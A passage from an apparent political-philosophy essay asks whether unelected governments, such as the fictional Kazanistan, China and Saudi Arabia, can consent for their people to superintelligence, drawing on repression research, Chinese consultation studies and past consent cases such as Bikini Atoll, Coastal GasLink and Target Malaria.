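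Many political scientists who study repression use the Political Terror Scale, which rates each country from 1 to 5 every year using reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. At level 1, the state does not imprison people for their views and torture is rare. At level 3, there is extensive political imprisonment, or a recent history of it, and political murders may be common. At level 5, the terror extends to the whole population. These ratings bear directly on consent, because if farmers can go to prison for opposing the government, their council's approval of superintelligence shows very little about whether they consent to it.

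Researchers often measure democracy with the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. It combines ratings of how a country chooses its leader, how far other institutions limit the leader's power, and how freely people can compete in politics. By convention, many researchers call a country democratic if it scores 6 or more.

Most earlier studies found that repression falls steadily as democracy increases. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, tested this on data from 1976 to 1996 without assuming a straight-line relationship. They found that democracy had no effect on human rights violations below a certain level. Above it, violations fell roughly in proportion as democracy increased. Rivera Celestino (2012), in *Violence Breeds Violence*, places that threshold at 8 on the Polity scale.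 By this estimate, a country that moved from −5 to 6 would become a democracy by the usual convention but could not expect less repression.

Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues (2005), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, tried to find out which parts of democracy affect repression. Their main analysis covered 1,384 observations from 1976 to 2001, each for one country in one year. They compared each country's institutions with its terror rating five years later, to avoid mistaking an effect of repression for a cause, and controlled for its earlier rating, its population and whether it was at war.

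A country's overall democracy score did not significantly predict its later repression, and neither did a score of 6 or more. Chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong about one time in four. But countries with the top rating on all the main components did have significantly less repression, a result that chance would produce about three times in a hundred. Competition between several parties and firm limits on the leader's power appeared to matter most. Countries that held competitive elections without either of these tended to have worse records, but this finding rests on a few cases, mostly in Latin America.

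Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the result to rulers' incentives. A leader who may lose the next election has good reason not to persecute rivals, because they could soon have the power to persecute him. Kazanistan's rulers have no such incentive, since nobody can vote them out. Gilabert would say that however many rights of dissent and appeal people have, they also need to be able to remove rulers who neglect their basic interests.

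The change to democracy can be dangerous too. Davenport studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 in *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* and found that democracy generally reduced both killing and political restrictions, but that democratisation tended to increase them. In *Stopping state repression*, Davenport and Appel (2022) study how large-scale violent repression ends. They treat it as a spell, like a war, and argue that it is "sticky", meaning that it rarely stops once it has started. *Book Talk* (2022), an interview about their book on the subject, is subtitled "Democracy Is the Antidote to State Repression". The two lines of work may be compatible, since democratisation could be risky for a fairly peaceful autocracy and still be the best hope for a country where the government is already killing people.

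Established democracies also abuse people, especially when voters are frightened. Rivera Celestino studied 49 democracies between 1981 and 2004 and found that those with higher murder rates committed more violations such as torture and unlawful killing. He cites research on Brazil, where the military police killed 6,021 people and the civil police 1,067 between 1994 and 2001. In a poll in Caracas, 32 per cent of respondents agreed that the police have a right to kill criminals. Elections restrain a government's abuses only while enough voters object to them.

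### What may be doing the work

Cohen doubts that the evidence supports the argument from results. Terrible events such as famine and tyranny are associated with the absence of democracy, but also with weak courts, a censored press and the absence of collective self-determination. The economist Amartya Sen observed that democracies do not have famines, and pointed to the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward. Cohen replies that China then lacked the rule of law and free speech as well as elections, so it is hard to know which absence to blame. Peter reports that the philosophers Lister and Reidy have also asked whether the rule of law explains the better record of democracies.

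The findings of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly support each side. A country could have constitutional limits on a leader's power without giving everyone a vote. But competition between parties, which Rawls's consultation hierarchy does not include, was the component of democracy most closely connected with less repression.

Lever suggests studying countries that had constitutional government before everyone could vote. Britain allowed some women to vote in 1918 and all women on equal terms with men in 1928. Swiss women won the vote in 1971 and women in Liechtenstein in 1984, so researchers can still ask people who lived through the change what difference it made. She admits that Switzerland was already fairly equal and consensual. Because these countries held elections throughout, they are better evidence of what happens to people who are excluded from voting than of what happens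 when nobody can vote for the government.

Lever also recommends Grant Miller's study of child survival in the United States, which uses the fact that states gave women the vote at different times. The method is promising because the states shared a federal constitution and a national government, so differences between them are less likely to come from the rule of law and more likely to come from the vote.

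Gilabert does not think anyone has to wait for such research. His argument requires only that famine and tyranny be considerably more likely without democracy, not that democracy be the only thing that prevents them. An enlightened despot could respect everyone's rights, but Gilabert thinks it would be irresponsible to decide which political rights people have based on that possibility. History supports him, since rulers were more likely to ignore manual workers and women when those groups had no effective political rights.

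This is a strong argument about which institutions a country should adopt, but it does not quite meet Rawls's condition that hierarchical regimes turn out to be always or nearly always oppressive. Davenport and Armstrong's result is a general pattern across many countries, which allows for exceptions. The two scales also do not record whether a government consults its people through their groups and answers their objections, so they cannot show how well governments that do this behave. Förster's search for real societies close to decency gives a better idea of how rare the exceptions are.

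The threshold also counts against many elected governments. If a score below 8 brings no improvement in human rights, then on this argument a country with regular elections, weak parties and a powerful president belongs with the autocracies. A test based on results would exclude its government as readily as Kazanistan's, and perhaps sooner if Kazanistan had the better human rights record.

So the argument from results, if it is sound, rules out consent by governments that repress their people, elected or not. It also gives everyone a reason to distrust an unelected government until it has shown that people can oppose it safely. If Kazanistan had imprisoned nobody for their opinions in fifty years, the argument would give little reason to reject its rulers' consent, even though the farmer would still have had no vote on the ban.

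## How consultation works in real states without elections

Rawls invented Kazanistan, so he could give it honest judges and patient rulers. Real governments consult people for their own reasons, and researchers have studied some of these consultations closely enough to compare them with Rawls's six guidelines. Most of the evidence comes from China, which is also the country without free elections most likely to face a real decision about superintelligence.

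### Angle's test of the Chinese system

Chinese citizens vote directly only for the people's congresses of townships and counties, as FPRI's *What's Happened to Democracy in China* (2010) explains. Delegates to the provincial and national congresses are elected indirectly. The government nevertheless calls its system a "whole-process people's democracy", as in the State Council Information Office's 2021 white paper *China: Democracy That Works*. Chinese theorists treat consultation as central to this system, as liberals treat elections as central to democracy.

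The system's official principle is democratic centralism. In Lenin's version, party members discuss a question openly, decide it, and then all carry out the decision. Taru Salmenkari's *Theoretical Implications of Democratic Centralism* explains that Chinese communists combined this with the "mass line", by which officials gather people's views, turn them into policy and adjust the policy based on experience. Salmenkari compares the process to a parliament, where members argue, the majority passes a law, and those who lost obey it while pressing for changes. The comparison omits that voters can replace the members of a parliament.

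In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Stephen Angle judges a reformed version of China's democratic centralism by Rawls's idea of a decent society and by the standards of contemporary Chinese political theory. He thought the system as it stood did not give people an adequate part in politics, but that a reformed one could, and he looked to consultative institutions, including comparable ones in Japan, as a way to improve it. His answer also depends on how much disagreement a decent society must tolerate. A party that claims to know the people's true interests may accept complaints about a road more readily than the fact that people want different things from life.

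The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference is the Chinese body most like Rawls's consultation hierarchy. Its national committee has more than 2,000 members, divided into sectors that include trade unions, agriculture, ethnic minorities, religion and eight small non-communist parties. A Chinese farmer or Buddhist therefore has someone in Beijing who is supposed to speak for them. But the sectors do not elect these members. Communist Party officials control the nominations, and the Conference can only advise. Independent unions and unregistered churches have no seats.

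The history of the mass line is another reason for caution. Salmenkari cites the political scientist Brantly Womack, who found that it lost much of its democratic character after the revolution. The communists had depended on ordinary people to survive as guerrillas, but once they won they had no rivals, and popular influence faded. Lowell Dittmer adds that the new leaders acquired mass media to speak to the people, who gained no comparable way to answer. This decline in influence fits Wiens's argument that rulers listen to people whose taxes or service they need.

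The Party has not developed as Angle hoped. In 2016 it revised its rules on political life and removed a section that required collective leadership and opposed arbitrary rule by one person. Thornton, in *Of Constitutions, Campaigns and Commissions*, finds that the Party calls democratic centralism "unchanging" but has understood it in very different ways over a century. Angle has since made a Confucian case for constitutional democracy, which Dongxian Jiang discusses.

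### Authoritarian deliberation

*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) explains how a government can consult people seriously without sharing power. It defines democracy as giving power, through votes and rights, to the people a decision affects, and deliberation as persuading people with reasons, without threats, payments or deceit. The two usually go together, but a ruler can listen to arguments, find one convincing and still keep all the power to decide. The paper calls this combination authoritarian deliberation. Officials choose the subject and the place, and try to stop the discussion from spreading to subjects they have not approved. Most of these discussions are local and concern municipal services or the economy.

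The practice grew quickly. Baogang He and Warren counted official documents about public hearings in a Chinese legal database and found 193 for 2001, 1,833 for 2010 and 1,476 for 2016. These counts don't show how well the hearings went, but some of the procedures are impressive. Haining keeps a pool of a hundred jurors, forty of them ordinary citizens, to hear petitions. Petitioners may choose their jury, and the city must announce the jurors' votes on the spot. When Baogang He proposed such juries at a Beijing workshop in 2005, officials dismissed the idea as "too idealistic".

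He and Warren suggest several reasons why the Party allows this. Consultation gives it information that subordinates might hide, draws protest into places it controls, and protects honest officials from accusations of corruption. It also spreads blame, because an official who can say "we decide" makes citizens share responsibility for a painful decision. The danger with superintelligence is that a government could consult its people, overrule them, and after a disaster hold them partly responsible because they had taken part.

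He and Warren think consultation may either make one-party rule more stable, which they expected in the short term, or gradually lead to democracy, although they know of no country where that has happened. One way it could happen is through disagreement that remains after a discussion, as when Kazanistan's farmers still refused after hearing the government's fuller reply. Officials can then hardly describe their own preference as the consensus. He and Warren report that Chinese leaders in this position increasingly hold a vote at a public meeting, organise a local referendum or leave the decision to the local people's congress.

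### Thirty projects in Zeguo

In 2005 the leaders of Zeguo, a township in eastern China, let a random sample of residents choose which public works to fund. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) reports that the township had a list of thirty possible projects that would cost about 137 million yuan, but expected to raise about 40 million. Its leaders promised to fund the projects the residents rated highest after discussing them, and they kept the promise. *Public Consultation Through Deliberation in China* suggests that no government had previously run such a poll itself and then carried out the result.

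The organisers drew 275 names from the household registration list and paid each participant 50 yuan, then about six dollars. On 9 April 2005, 257 people came. They met in sixteen small groups, led by local schoolteachers whom the organisers had trained to hide their own opinions. The groups discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each project and prepared questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. After the discussion, 235 people completed the questionnaire again, but many skipped some of the projects, so between 81 and 167 people rated any one project both before and after.

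Participants rated projects from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 1 (extremely important). After one day with balanced information, their support for the early stage of a town-wide sewage system rose from 0.89 to 0.97, and support for two other sewage projects rose by about 0.16 each. Support for the second stage of Wenchang Park, a sort of town square that its promoters thought would be good for the city's image, fell from 0.52 to 0.35. Only about a fifth of the participants had finished high school, and more than 60 per cent were farmers. The result is evidence against the view that ordinary people cannot weigh a technical question, although a sewage system is much easier to understand than an AI system.

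The exercise had limits. Local officials drew up the list of projects, so residents could choose only among those that officials already liked. About two-thirds of the participants were men, because each household had some choice in who answered the questionnaire. Zeguo also had about 120,000 migrants, as many as its permanent residents. A household registration list normally leaves migrants out, though they would use the drains too. The poll also took place only because the local Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, was willing to hold it and accept the result. "Many officials don't want to give up this power," Baogang He says in Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*.

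### Who gets a reply

Rawls requires officials to answer objections. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested whether Chinese county governments answer citizens at all. After the central government ordered local governments in 2007 to be more open, most counties set up websites with a forum for questions and complaints. The researchers posted a request on 2,103 of these forums, posing as a citizen who needed help getting Dibao, a payment for people on very low incomes. Some versions added a vague threat of collective action, some a threat to complain to a higher level of government, and some a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member. The researchers checked for replies after ten and twenty working days.

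About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the reply rate by eight to ten percentage points, while claiming loyalty made no significant difference. Officials were also more likely to post their answer publicly if the writer had hinted at collective action.

The case for helping the writer was the same in every version, so the extra replies were a response to pressure. A government that follows Rawls's procedure answers an objection because of its merits. The requests were also easy to meet, since they were for information about an existing benefit. Chen and colleagues did not test how officials treat someone who thinks a national policy is wrong, and they would have had good reason not to, since they took care to avoid harming anyone or arousing suspicion.

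### Comments on draft laws

Chinese lawmakers and ministries also publish many drafts and invite comments online. In a study of health policy, Yoel Kornreich found that the government was more likely to change a draft when more people asked for the change. A proposed revision of criminal procedure would have let the police hold some suspects outside the normal detention system without telling their families, a practice called "residential surveillance". The law that China adopted in 2012 requires the police to notify the family within 24 hours in most cases, but it still lets them hold people suspected of certain crimes in a place of their choosing. Steven Balla, a political scientist who writes for The Regulatory Review, therefore overstates the effect of public comments when he credits them with helping to steer China away from legalising the practice.

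Teets (2024), in *Listening and Learning*, gives the most detailed account of who has influence under Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012. She compared successive drafts of the Charity Law, which governs how charities register and raise money, with the reports of expert meetings held between drafts. She also interviewed people at five charities and research institutes. They used four channels at once:

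| Channel | Who can take part | Effect on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation with officials | Those whom officials invite | Strong |
| Conferences that send officials a joint report | A wide range of groups | Strong |
| Comments on the official website | Anyone, but only officials see them | Weak, unless very many people agree |
| Publicity in the media | Anyone | No sign of a direct effect |

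Teets found that the legislature listened to experts. The experts wanted more charities to be able to raise money from the public, and the revised law lets a charity apply to do so after one year instead of two. Two articles proposed by one foundation appeared almost word for word in the next draft. But officials also had their own concerns, especially about which level of government should supervise charities, and they kept raising this although the experts had hardly mentioned it. By the last round of meetings the experts were discussing it too, and had dropped their earlier requests about tax. A representative of the same foundation told Teets that the government ignores any suggestion that is "too advanced for the times", however many people make it.

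Well-connected groups sometimes received a letter of thanks or learned the outcome in advance, but small groups had to read the next draft to find out whether anybody had listened. Teets also argues that Xi's government increasingly prefers to consult people individually. Someone who comments alone on a website never hears the other side, whereas people at a conference can change one another's minds. Rawls's assemblies are much more like the conferences.

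### China's rules for generative AI

China has used this procedure for AI. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The public had until 10 May to comment by email, post or a government website. The regulator published the final rules with six other agencies on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

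| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone developing or using these systems to serve the public | Research and internal use are expressly exempt |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is accurate and objective | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
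| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Safety review | Before any service opens to the public | For services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |

Nearly all of these changes eased the requirements on developers. No one could have complied with the original requirement about output, since language models make mistakes. Lawyers, academics and people in the industry criticised the draft publicly while the regulator was collecting comments. The regulator did not publish the comments or explain how it had handled them, so outsiders cannot tell whose arguments succeeded. The other agencies, some of which are responsible for economic growth, may have influenced the changes as much as the public critics did. The final version kept the rule that output must uphold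 "core socialist values".

On 27 December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI systems that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with their users, again allowing about a month for written comments. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of talking to such a system, and bring in a human when a user spoke of suicide. Parents, teachers and doctors know things about this subject that engineers do not, so a wide consultation could improve the rules a good deal. But in both cases officials had already limited the question to how companies should offer a product, and did not ask people whether anyone should build more powerful systems.

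### A council appointed by a king

In some monarchies, the ruler instead consults a standing council. The king of Saudi Arabia appoints all 150 members of the Consultative Council, the Majlis al-Shura, for four-year terms. He chooses scholars and people with expertise, and since 2013 at least a fifth of the members have had to be women. The members do not represent groups. The king decides whether the Shia, the country's largest religious minority, have any seats. The 2022 census counted 13.4 million foreigners among the country's 32.2 million residents, and they have no seats.

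Under the council's founding law of 1992, the king issues laws and treaties after the council has reviewed them. The council would therefore review a treaty that lifted a ban on superintelligence, and could vote against it but not block it. If the council and the cabinet disagree, the question goes back to the council, which may change or repeat its opinion, and then the king decides. The king can also dissolve the council and appoint another.

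Members swear loyalty to their religion, then to the king and the country, and promise to keep state secrets. If the king showed them a frightening report on the risks of superintelligence, their oath would forbid them to warn the people it concerned. Rawls complained that caliphs used consultation to obtain a commitment of loyalty, and this oath raises a similar concern.

The sultan of Oman issues the laws, but he hears from some people he did not choose. Citizens have elected one of the country's two councils by universal adult suffrage since 2003, and the sultan appoints the other. This comes closer than a fully appointed council to the consulted bodies Rawls describes, which are elected, though Omanis vote by district and not as members of a trade or faith.

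### Good rulers and good results

Some defenders of China's system would say that this attention to procedure is a mistake. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends political meritocracy, the selection of leaders for their ability and character. His model has elections in villages and towns, experiments at the middle levels, and national leaders who have passed examinations and governed provinces well. In a review of the book titled *Meritocracy with Chinese Characteristics*, Hutzler points out that the idea of ordinary people choosing their own leaders is still revolutionary in the long run of history. Tongdong Bai's *Against Political Equality* makes a Confucian case for government of the people and for the people, but not by the people. Bai wants a hybrid regime that combines popular elections with chambers chosen by merit.

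Others rely more on results. Wang, in *Representative Democracy and Representational Democracy*, argues that Western governments have the forms of democracy but are controlled by money, while China's government does what its people want without those forms. Wang cites surveys in which Chinese people say they are very satisfied with their government. Political scientists call this kind of support performance legitimacy, and He and Warren agree that the Party depends heavily on it.

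This view is appealing for decisions about superintelligence. Few voters could assess a safety test, and an official with thirty years of experience in government may take risk more seriously than a politician facing an election next spring. If the only question were who would decide best, elections would not automatically be the better method.

Consent, however, depends on who has given permission. An adviser who has managed a widow's savings brilliantly for twenty years still cannot mortgage her house without asking, even if she is delighted with him and he knows far more about money than she does. Wenar made the same point about oil. Similarly, high satisfaction in a survey is an opinion about what the government has already done and does not authorise it to do anything new.

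Rawls's objection concerns how such rulers may come to treat dissenters. A meritocrat believes that the people at the top understand public affairs better than everybody else, so an official who is a meritocrat will be tempted to treat a farmer's objection as a sign of ignorance. This is the paternalism that Rawls ruled out. But a country could select its rulers by examination and still require them to answer every objection on its merits, and able rulers ought to be good at answering. Ability could therefore improve consultation without replacing it. Bell himself sees a difficulty in justifying meritocracy to the people it excludes from power, and he suggests that a government might have to hold a referendum on the system. In suggesting this, he gives up the claim that good results are enough to justify it.

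### How the real systems score

| Rawls's guideline | China's national system | Saudi Arabia's council |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rulers consult every group | Partly met: many groups have seats, but independent unions and churches do not | Not met: no group has a right to a seat |
| 2. Everyone belongs to a group | Partly met: the official sectors are broad, but the Party defines them | Not met: the council does not divide people into groups |
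| 3. Each group has a body that includes some of its own members | Partly met: members often come from the group, but the group does not choose them | Not met |
| 4. The rulers weigh each view and explain the decision | Rarely met: officials use some comments and seldom explain why they reject the rest | Mostly not met: the king hears an opinion and owes no public answer |
| 5. The decision follows the country's special priorities | Met in form: the Party publishes long-term national goals | Met in form: the Basic Law makes the Quran and the Sunna the constitution |
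| 6. The terms for each group are fair and explicit | Partly met: laws are public, but the reasoning and evidence often are not | Partly met, for the same reason |

Both governments do best on the fifth guideline, which any government with an official doctrine can easily satisfy. But the priorities are supposed to be the people's own, and neither government has tested whether they are. The most serious failure is on the fourth guideline, because rulers who consult people without giving reasons for their decisions are only collecting information.

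Rawls first requires a society to honour basic human rights, and both countries also fail that test, before the guidelines apply. Saudi Arabia forbids non-Muslims to worship in public, which Kazanistan allows. Baogang He and Mark Warren describe growing pressure on dissidents and universities in China under Xi, and a ban on discussing constitutional democracy. A Chinese critic may also have to fear being placed under residential surveillance.

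Zeguo did better than either national system, partly by departing from Rawls. It consulted people as individuals, chosen by lot, so every registered resident had roughly the same chance of taking part, apart from the bias towards men. Its leaders also bound themselves to the result in advance, which Rawls never asks rulers to do. Residents who disliked the ranking could at least see that their neighbours had made it, within limits the officials had set. The participants were choosing among roads, parks and drains for one township, and Jiang could have cancelled the consultation at any time before he made his promise.

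## Past cases in which unelected authorities decided on a technology

A bad choice in Zeguo would have cost its residents little more than money. Unelected leaders have also had to answer on their people's behalf when outsiders wanted to test nuclear weapons on their land, build a gas pipeline across it or release genetically modified mosquitoes. International law has a standard for such answers that does not require an election.

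### Consent by a people's own procedures

In September 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Under Article 18, indigenous peoples may take part in decisions affecting their rights through representatives chosen "in accordance with their own procedures". Under Article 19, states are to consult a people's own representative institutions in good faith to obtain its "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect that people. Article 32 sets a similar rule for projects that affect a people's land or resources, such as mines and dams.

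Consent is free if nobody coerces or manipulates the people giving it, prior if they give it before the decision takes effect, and informed if they know what the project involves and what could go wrong. The representatives may be hereditary chiefs, a council of elders or an assembly of the whole community, so unelected people can give legally recognised consent. This is the closest international law comes to supporting the claim by Kazanistan's rulers that they can consent on their people's behalf.

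The Declaration is not a treaty, so its force in court depends largely on each country's own law. Some lawyers think it lets a people veto a project, while others think a state must sincerely try to obtain consent but may go ahead without it, which resembles Rawls's consultation. But Article 10 clearly rules out relocating a people without its free, prior and informed consent and an agreement on fair compensation.

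One can judge a case by asking whether people knew what they were agreeing to, whether they could have refused, and whether anybody answered their objections. Wenar's conditions for the sale of a country's oil cover most of the first two questions, and Rawls's duty to reply covers the third.

### Bikini Atoll, 1946

Bikini is a ring of small islands in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific. American forces captured it from Japan in 1944. In December 1945 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff chose it for the first atomic tests after the war, and President Truman approved the operation on 10 January 1946, before anyone had asked the 167 people who lived on Bikini. These dates come from the Nuclear Claims Tribunal's *In the Matter of the People of Bikini, et al*, a 2001 ruling on compensation.

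Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor, first approached the islanders' paramount chief, who ruled several atolls. The anthropologist Robert Kiste reports in *The Bikinians* that, before visiting the islanders, Wyatt obtained the chief's consent to move them. The two men flew to Bikini on Sunday 10 February. After church, Wyatt compared the islanders to the children of Israel, described the power of the bomb, and told them that scientists wanted to use it for the good of mankind and to end all world wars. He then asked whether they would "sacrifice your island for the welfare of all men", according to Navy records quoted by Weisgall (1980), the islanders' lawyer.

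After the islanders talked it over, their local chief, Juda, gave their answer. In the Navy's version, he said that if the United States and the world's scientists wanted the atoll for a development that would benefit all mankind, his people would be pleased to go elsewhere. Jack Niedenthal's history of Bikini, which the National Security Archive cites, gives his reply as "We will go believing that everything is in the hands of God." This sounds more like resignation to an order than the agreement to a proposal in the Navy's version. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), Wyatt told the islanders that they must leave, rather than asking them.

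The Navy wanted the islanders' consent on film, so cameramen recorded a re-enactment of Wyatt's visit on 7 March, the day the islanders left. The footage archive CriticalPast describes sailors using a clapboard before the scenes, and Wyatt responding to Juda's answer with "everything being at God's hands it must be good". The islanders had already repeated a church service three times to give photographers better angles, and the Navy had delayed the departure by a day for the press. An American official, quoted in *Time*, called the removal "one hell of a good sales job".

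The islanders did not know what they were agreeing to. American representatives told them they could return after the tests, which were due to end in early 1947. Wyatt had asked the Navy what compensation he could offer, and learned that he could promise only a chance to submit claims. In the autumn of 1945, experts on the American bomb project had warned that an underwater explosion would contaminate the sea and damage fish over a large area. Nothing in the accounts of Wyatt's speech suggests that he told the islanders, who lived on fish, about this warning.

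They could not realistically refuse either. Weisgall points out that they had just seen the Americans defeat Japan, and that American ships had been bringing them food and free medical care. Weisgall was their lawyer and had reason to stress this, but Kiste, who was not, also doubts that they thought they had a choice. They were used to taking orders from the paramount chief and from colonial governments, and this time both wanted them to leave.

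Nine of the eleven heads of families chose Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll with about a quarter of Bikini's land. The Navy left the islanders there with a few weeks' food and announced that they were "delighted, enthusiastic about the atomic bomb". Many of the fish were poisonous. Within two months the islanders asked to go home, and the Navy refused. In early 1948 a medical officer found them starving. The Navy moved them to a camp on Kwajalein, and later that year they settled on Kili, a single island with no lagoon, where they could not use their skills as lagoon fishermen.

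Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 23 nuclear bombs at Bikini. The largest, in March 1954, had the force of about 750 Hiroshima bombs, and its fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. Ninety per cent of the people of Rongelap suffered skin damage and hair loss. Even free and informed consent from Juda, the Bikinians' leader, could not have covered the people of these two atolls, because he did not speak for them.

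In 1968 President Johnson declared Bikini safe, and some families went back. American scientists had assumed that each person would eat nine grams of coconut a day, but the true figure was closer to 600 or 700. By 1975 the islanders had become suspicious and sued to stop the resettlement until the government surveyed the atoll properly. They told the court they could not "make an intelligent decision" without knowing the risks. In 1978, after tests showed dangerous levels of radiation in their bodies, the government moved 139 people off the island again. The Tribunal later linked the radiation there to the lymphoma that killed an eleven-year-old boy.

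The Tribunal awarded the Bikinians $563,315,500. According to the People of Bikini, who sued again in 2006, it had only enough money to pay them $2,279,000, less than half of one per cent. Their claim conflicted with an agreement meant to settle every nuclear claim against the United States. Islanders had approved that agreement in a 1983 vote, according to *Supreme Court*, The Christian Science Monitor's report on the end of the case. But a vote on compensation decades later cannot count as consent to the removal. Paula Gaviria Betancur, a UN expert on displaced people, made a similar point in 2024, saying that such agreements aimed "to codify displacement" to which the islanders could not reasonably have consented (UN News, 2024).

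The paramount chief also lost standing with the Bikinians, because he had agreed to the move but could not protect them on Rongerik or take them home. Kili attracted them partly because no paramount chief controlled it, and in 1980 Weisgall reported that they still refused to recognise the man who claimed authority over Bikini.

### Coastal GasLink, 2018 to 2023

In British Columbia, two sets of leaders claimed to speak for the same people and gave opposite answers, whereas at Bikini everyone who mattered to the Navy gave the same answer.

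Coastal GasLink is a pipeline that carries natural gas about 670 kilometres across northern British Columbia to an export plant at Kitimat. Its builder, TC Energy, announced on 2 October 2018 that construction would go ahead. The company said it had signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route (EnergyNow, 2020). In *Coastal GasLink Pipeline Ltd. v. Huson* (2019), a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia noted a forecast that these agreements would bring the 20 communities more than $338 million over the life of the pipeline. Indigenous businesses also stood to receive more than $620 million in contracts.

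Part of the Coastal GasLink pipeline's route crosses the territory of the Wet'suwet'en, who have two systems of government. The elected band councils operate under the Indian Act, a federal law from 1876. All five councils voted for the pipeline, according to UBC Wiki's *The Wet'suwet'en Nation, British Columbia, Canada and the Coastal GasLink pipeline*. In the older system, 13 houses, each with its own head chief, make the decisions. Hereditary chiefs hold that they represent the people's rights to the land. They rejected the pipeline and denied that the councils could approve it outside the reserves.

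Some opponents had already put their own version of free, prior and informed consent into practice. Around 2012, a group led by Freda Huson put two gates on a bridge over the Morice River and required visitors to go through a consent procedure before crossing. The group let a logging company through but turned away pipeline staff, officials and police. Huson was both the group's spokesperson and an elected member of a band council, so the people in the two systems overlapped.

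At the company's request, Justice Marguerite Church ordered the group on 14 December 2018 to stop blocking the road. On 7 January 2019 police broke through a second blockade and arrested fourteen people. Church granted a longer-lasting injunction on 31 December 2019. The defendants had argued that they were enforcing Wet'suwet'en law. As the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Coastal GasLink Pipeline Ltd. v. Huson 2019 BCSC 2264* explains, Church held that indigenous customary law does not generally take effect within Canadian law by itself. A month before this ruling, British Columbia had passed a law committing the province to bring its legislation into line with the UN Declaration.

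West Coast Environmental Law recounts that hereditary chiefs then issued the company an eviction notice. Protesters blocked railways across Canada in early 2020. That May, the federal and provincial governments signed an agreement with the hereditary chiefs about their claim to the land, and several elected chiefs complained that nobody had consulted them properly. TC Energy finished laying the pipe in 2023.

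Both sides seem to have known what they were accepting or rejecting. The company spent years in consultation and moved part of the route south of the town of Houston, as the University of Victoria's *Kawaskimhon fact pattern* (2023) records. In April 2019 it also negotiated terms of access with people at Huson's camp. The opponents therefore received some answers, but they could not refuse the project. Canadian governments must consult indigenous peoples about such projects, but this duty does not generally give those peoples a veto. The elected councils that signed also had limited choice, because a council that turned down the money might have got the pipeline anyway.

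Neither the elected councils' approval of the pipeline nor the hereditary chiefs' refusal is enough to settle whether the Wet'suwet'en consented. The councils govern reserves, and the pipeline runs through land outside them. Hereditary chiefs were the claimants when the Wet'suwet'en and the neighbouring Gitxsan claimed their territory in a case that reached Canada's Supreme Court in 1997. The court ordered a new trial, which never took place, so no court has decided who owns the land. But a member of a house who wanted a job on the pipeline had no vote with which to outweigh the chief.

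*Court Finds Indigenous Law Not A Defence To An Injunction*, a legal commentary on vLex, interprets the judgment as confirming that the authorised band council speaks for a First Nation on consultation and benefit agreements. On that reading, a company should deal with the council under Canadian law. Article 18 of the Declaration, however, concerns representatives whom the people itself has chosen by its own procedures. Canada designed the councils, so holding elections for them does not automatically make them the people's own institution.

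### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso, 2025

Target Malaria, a research project supported by the Gates Foundation, has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. Because only female mosquitoes bite, its researchers engineered males that father almost entirely male offspring. They hope eventually to use a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. The mosquitoes they released in 2025 had no gene drive, so the change should gradually die out.

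According to its own announcement (Target Malaria, 2025), the project had authorisation from the National Biosafety Agency on 11 July, a favourable opinion from the environmental agency on 15 July, approval from a research ethics committee, and the agreement of the communities where it would work. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, according to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025).

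A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project throughout the country. Officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and promised to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a coup in September 2022, led the government that both allowed the release and ended the project. The National Biosafety Agency, which gave its authorisation six weeks before the shutdown, worked under the research ministry's technical supervision.

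Campaigners had objected to the project for years. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025) lists their complaints about ecological risk, ethics and a lack of transparency. Kupferschmidt describes a disinformation campaign before the raid on the laboratory and reports that the government cited a lack of public support, but Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found no clear reasons in the ministry's announcement.

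Target Malaria asked the villages before the release, which suggests that they could have said no. It did not explain in its announcement who spoke for the villages, what the researchers told them, or how many villagers disagreed. A village chief's signature, a show of hands and a unanimous meeting would be different kinds of agreement.

The villages could refuse the mosquitoes for themselves but could not insist on having them. This is sensible because mosquitoes fly and a national government has to consider the neighbours. Requiring both the villages and the government to agree also makes a reckless release less likely. But the government owed an explanation to the people who had agreed as well as to those who objected. Malaria kills thousands of people in Burkina Faso every year, so if the research would have worked, stopping it will also lead to deaths. A government that can end a project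 overnight without explanation could approve a dangerous one the same way.

### When unelected consent has failed

| Case | Who answered | Did they know what was involved? | Could they refuse? | Did anyone answer their objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | The paramount chief, then Juda for the islanders: yes | No | Not realistically | No: the Navy rejected their request to go home |
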